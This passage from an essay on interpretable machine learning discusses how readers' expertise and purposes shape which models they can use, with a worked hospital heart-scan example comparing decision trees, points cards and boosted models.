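Readers differ in their knowledge of the subject, their skill with numbers, their familiarity with the type of model and their purpose. Most of the experiments above remove differences in subject knowledge by design. Aliens' diets and unnamed features are equally unfamiliar to everyone, and Piltaver and colleagues chose animals because everyone knows about them. This makes models easier to compare, but the experiments cannot show how much a cardiologist's knowledge helps with a model of heart disease, or whether that knowledge leads the cardiologist to assume things the model does not contain.

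The experiments also leave out some readers. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Many of the others were probably hurrying to collect their payment, but some may have been unable to read the rules. Slack and colleagues required participants to have at least a high school education, and still suspected that some did not understand the arithmetic tasks. These studies would exclude many patients and loan applicants.

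Two experiments compare readers with different technical experience on the same models. Piltaver and colleagues compared researchers who had doctorates in data mining to students who had taken at least an introductory course.

| Task | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Say which features must change for an animal to get another label | 96% | 83% |
| Find an unusual property within a class of animals | 89% | 64% |

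The two groups did equally well at checking whether a tree agreed with a statement, and both rarely misclassified an animal. Experience therefore mattered most when people had to do more than follow a path through the tree. It is unclear how the results would extend to people who have never seen a decision tree, since even the students had some training.

In the other experiment, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted the actions of a computer-controlled agent from a description of its rules. Overall, they did better with trees than with text, but people with little computer science experience did better with one version of the text than with the tree.

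These two experiments are too few to determine what limits would suit doctors, patients or judges. But they show that the difference between groups can depend on the task, and that the best description for one group may not be best for another.

A reader's purpose also affects which limit is useful:

- **Builders** look for faults in the model, so they need to understand how its parts interact.
- **Decision-makers**, such as doctors, need to recognise cases in which they should overrule it.
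- **People decided about** need the reason for their own result and a way to change it.
- **Auditors** need to find groups that the model treats badly, including groups that nobody has named in advance.

For a patient, the length of one path may matter more than the size of the tree. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to the public, one participant looking at house prices wanted only their own position on the tree marked. Some others thought even a two-feature, two-layer tree was unnecessary on the first screen. An auditor, however, has to read every branch. Piltaver and colleagues found that the number of leaves mattered more for discovering unusual properties than for their other tasks, because people had to scan the whole tree.

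### A separate class for each group

Dziugaite and colleagues classify each model as either interpretable or not. To allow for different readers, let H_I(u) be the set of models in H that group u of readers can use for its purpose. Someone then has to decide how to combine these sets.

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier to recommend which patients should have a heart scan. Clinicians must be able to spot cases in which the recommendation is probably wrong. Patients must be able to say what change in their condition would alter it. The hospital includes a model in a group's set if at least 80% of the group can do its task. Suppose tests give these results:

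| Model | Risk | Clinicians who succeed | Patients who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with two questions | 20% | 85% | 90% |
| Points card with blood tests | 14% | 90% | 55% |
| Tree of reported symptoms | 17% | 60% | 85% |
| Boosted trees | 12% | 20% | 10% |

The clinicians' set contains the two-question tree and the points card. The patients' set contains the two-question tree and the symptom tree.

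If every group must approve a model, the permitted models are those in the intersection of the groups' sets, which here contains only the two-question tree. Everyone can use this tree, but it makes 600 more errors per 10,000 patients than the points card. Adding another group can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it, and with enough groups it may be empty.

If approval by any one group is enough, the permitted models are those in the union of the groups' classes, and the hospital would choose the points card. Using the union weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly. Combining two classes of equal size at most doubles the number of models, which would raise the guarantee for depth-3 trees from 12 to about 12.1 percentage points. The larger problem is that 45% of patients cannot use the chosen model.

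Each group could have its own model, with clinicians using the points card and patients the symptom tree. The two models have error rates of 14% and 17%, so they disagree on at least 3% of patients and possibly on as many as 31%. If the hospital acts on the card, the symptom tree is only a surrogate for it, and some patients will get an explanation for a recommendation that the hospital did not make.

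Describing one model in different ways for different readers avoids disagreement if the descriptions are equivalent. For example, a card might give 2 points for being 60 or over, 1 for high blood pressure and 1 for diabetes, and recommend a scan at 2 points. The sentence "you need a scan if you are 60 or over, or if you have both high blood pressure and diabetes" describes the same function. If clinicians approve only the card and patients approve only the sentence, they have no approved form in common, although both groups can understand the function.

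A function is then permitted if it has an approved written form for every group. This is a weaker requirement than a single form that everybody approves, so it may allow a more accurate model. However, someone must write each description, prove that the descriptions are equivalent and test them on readers. The approach also fails if every equivalent description for one group is too long. This happens, for example, when the function is "at least three of five" and the only format the group knows is a decision tree, which needs 19 tests. The hospital could instead give patients only the sufficient reason for their own result, but this would not help a patient group that wanted to audit the whole model.

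**A graded score.** The hospital could choose the model that minimises

risk + C · (1 − average success rate).

With C = 0.25 and equal weight for both groups, this selects the points card. If patients count three times as much as clinicians, it selects the symptom tree, which 40% of clinicians cannot use for their task. A graded score has no sharp cut-off, so it treats a success rate of 79% much like one of 81%, which is sensible because with 100 readers the margin of error around 80% is about 8 points. But the hospital must choose C and the weights, and a high average can hide a group that does badly.

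Teaching people can also enlarge H_I(u) without changing the model. Piltaver and colleagues noticed that people improved as they answered more questions, so they varied the question order to keep this from distorting the results. A hospital can reasonably train its doctors to use a points card, but not a patient who comes in for a single appointment.

A hospital with these two groups would probably do best to start with one model and several descriptions of it. Everyone then gets an explanation of the same decision, and the hospital can test each description separately. If there is no description that patients can read, the hospital has to choose between a less accurate model and one that many patients cannot use.

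### Learning what a reader finds simple

Some methods use feedback from readers instead of a fixed limit. Slack and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Lage and others that includes user studies in the search for an accurate and interpretable model and is designed to need few of them. In experiments with decision trees, the measure of simplicity it ended up optimising differed between datasets. It might be the number of nodes for some and the average path length for others. A hospital that used one measure for all its models could therefore be restricting some of them in the wrong way.

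A program could also learn a separate measure for each user, for example by repeatedly asking which of two models looks simpler. This would suit someone building a model for their own use better than a court or a bank, where many people must be able to examine the same model. Users' preferences may also be a poor guide to how well they understand a model, because someone can prefer a model for its tidy appearance and still misread it. The program could instead ask users to predict a model's outputs and learn from their errors, although this would take them longer than choosing between two models.

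The hospital should collect any such feedback on models fitted to separate data and settle on the measure before training the final model. Otherwise the set of permitted models would depend on the training sample.

### Is interpretability merely subjective?

Interpretability can depend on the reader without being a matter of opinion. Even if every group, and perhaps every person, has its own set of interpretable models, calling a model interpretable need not merely express a preference. Whether someone can read Portuguese depends on the person, but a test can settle it. Similarly, in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, 64% of participants answered both questions about a tree correctly, whether or not they found the tree simple.

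People's ratings are a useful supplement to a test of their performance, but a weak substitute for it. The two sometimes agree. Piltaver and colleagues found that questions people rated as difficult also took longer to answer, and Lage and colleagues found a similar pattern. But Lage and colleagues point out that their participants may have preferred quick tasks because finishing sooner raised their hourly pay. In the first apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people had slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but did not follow its predictions any more closely.

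A test must also show that people used the model. Many people can predict that a news classifier will label a football report as sport without knowing how it works. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) therefore asks participants to classify each text before they see an explanation, and then to predict the model's output using the explanation. An improvement between the two stages is better evidence of this than a high score in the second.

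Human studies are slow and expensive, and researchers can increasingly use language models as test subjects instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can answer without using the explanation. One version of the paper's instructions tells the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answer even if its own answer would differ. But even a language model that relied entirely on the explanation would provide little evidence about what a worried patient could do with it.

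The objection is partly right, because measurement cannot determine which task matters, how many people must succeed or whose failure is acceptable. The hospital's 80% requirement lets it approve a description that one patient in five cannot use. A test can identify those patients, but it cannot show whether the hospital owes them a different explanation. The hospital should decide what it owes its patients and staff before it sees which model those decisions would lead it to choose.
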